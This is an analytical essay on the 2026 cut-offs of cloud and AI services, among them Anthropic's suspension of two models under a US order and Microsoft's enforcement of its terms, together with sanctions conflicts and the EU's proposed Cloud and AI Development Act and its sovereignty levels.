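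A second answer is that staying neutral is also a choice. Once Microsoft had evidence about the recordings, continuing to store them would have meant taking money for a use its own terms forbid. Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that every company decides what to offer its customers. This argument is convincing for a firm with many competitors but less so when three companies hold most of the market, although the Israeli ministry apparently had an alternative to Microsoft.

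Governments also ask companies to cut off sanctioned people and businesses, since sanctions would achieve little if banks and suppliers ignored them. But governments disagree about whom to cut off. The United States sanctioned an official of a court that the Netherlands hosts and the EU supports, and the EU sanctioned a refiner that India wants to keep running. The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions, though a defense lawyer cited by Azernews thinks this protection would not necessarily remove the risk for banks. A bank may fear losing its American business more than a fine in Europe.

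Some of these problems are easy to reduce. A regulator can answer questions about an unclear order before companies start dropping customers, as the Treasury did for the ICC's software in October 2026. A company could promise customers notice, written reasons and an outside review when it enforces its own terms. Neither step would help a customer that a government has clearly ordered the company to drop.

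### Cut-offs in 2026

The largest cut-off of 2026 was by Anthropic, an AI developer rather than a hyperscaler, which shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, barred foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the models, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled both models for everyone that day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

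*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the government acted after Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 with stricter safeguards, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds regained access soon afterward.

In September, many Chinese users of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon and Microsoft lost their accounts, according to Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*. Anthropic's terms have excluded Chinese-controlled companies since 2025. Some of the accounts were registered in Singapore, and Leiphone says they were identified through a Sunday that China had made a working day to make up for a holiday. The accounts were presumably busy that day, while offices in Singapore were closed. This test could also catch a Singaporean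 firm that worked that weekend.

Hyperscalers can also cut off a customer by mistake. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, suffered a major outage and blamed Google Cloud for "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status". Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, reports that Railway had no notice. Railway's customers also lost service, and they had no contract with Google through which to complain.

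### What Microsoft promised Europe

In April 2025, shortly before the reports about Khan's email, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could take over if it lost in court. Milward similarly told the British Parliament that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end".

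Even if Microsoft sued, it would have to obey a valid order to cut off service unless a judge suspended the order, and American judges often defer to the government on national security. Anthropic had to switch its models off within hours and could restore them only after more than two weeks of negotiation. Microsoft's pledge to sue covers only governments, so it would not have helped Nayara, and it may not cover an individual official under sanctions.

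Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 concerned the disclosure of data rather than a cut-off of service. Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, said under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened. The risk comes from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law under which American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Farrell and Newman would class this as using a network to gather information, and a cut-off as denying access to the network. A customer can reduce the risk of disclosure by encrypting its data and keeping the key, but encryption doesn't help if the service stops.

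American companies now offer several kinds of cloud with more European control. Microsoft sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that can run certain workloads for a time while disconnected from the company. Amazon has set up a separate European cloud with local staff, but still owns it. Google works with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales, and S3NS runs Google's technology under French control. An American order would have less direct power over S3NS than over Amazon's European cloud, but S3NS would still need Google's software updates.

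### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed going further on June 3, 2026. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) notes that three foreign hyperscalers control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. It warns that foreign decisions could disrupt services, among other dangers.

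The proposal would make public bodies assess how much protection each of their uses of the cloud needs, and then buy from a provider that meets one of four levels. An analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, gives the Commission's assumptions about how much work would fall into most of them:

| Level | Main requirement | Share of public-sector work | Open to American companies? |
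|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | about 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU; protection from foreign sanctions and data demands | about 20% | Perhaps, if they separate their European operations |
| 3 | European ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries | about 9% (the remainder) | Only through a joint venture |
| 4 | No exceptions, and control over all the software | about 1% | No |

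The first level would not have prevented any of Microsoft's cut-offs. Microsoft could disable the Israeli storage even though it was in the Netherlands. Protection against sanctions starts at the second level, but an American parent company can't promise to ignore American law, so much depends on whether its European subsidiary could keep operating without the parent. S3NS might reach the third level but would probably fail the fourth, which excludes software whose development a foreign company controls, as Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains.

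The effect on the market would be small. The top two levels cover about a tenth of public-sector work. If, for illustration, the public sector bought a fifth of all cloud services, moving that entire tenth from American to European providers would raise the European share of the market from 15 to 17 percent. Public buyers could also favor bidders that do research and manufacturing in the EU, but this would count for only 15 of 120 points in scoring bids.

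Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the proposal would probably preserve the status quo because it treats dependence as a problem of information security. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the proposal discriminatory and warns that it will fragment the market (Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). In late November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to oppose foreign rules that could keep American technology companies from winning contracts, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026). His instruction may confirm some Europeans' suspicion that the US government sees their dependence as an advantage.

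The act was still a proposal when EPRS updated its European Parliament briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), on November 18. William Fry does not expect it to be adopted before 2027.

### European clouds with American chips

The Commission also wants to triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. For now, most of the chips for new AI data centers will come from Nvidia and TSMC. The proposal leaves chips to a separate review of the EU's Chips Act. Europe could therefore end up buying more from American chip designers even as it buys less from American cloud companies.

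That would still be an improvement, because a chip is harder to take away than an account. A customer of an American cloud could lose access to everything in an afternoon. Suppose instead that the customer used a European provider that replaces a fifth of its chips every year. If the United States stopped all chip sales, the provider would still have 80 percent of its chips after one year and 40 percent after three. It would fall behind, and Nvidia might stop supplying software updates, but its customers would have time to negotiate or find another supplier.

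The ICC hardly needs AI chips for its email, because it can run openDesk on ordinary servers, which are far easier to find. A European company that wants to train a large AI model has no comparable alternative.

European ownership can protect a cloud company's European customers from some American orders, but the company is still subject to American rules about whom it serves, such as the November 2026 limits on renting to Chinese companies.

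Europe has its own chokepoint in ASML. If Washington cut off European data centers, the Dutch government could stop ASML from delivering machines to the plants that make Nvidia's chips. Both sides would lose so much that neither is likely to act first. But the cut-offs so far have involved smaller disputes, such as the one over a prosecutor's email, and the threat is far too large to be credible in those.
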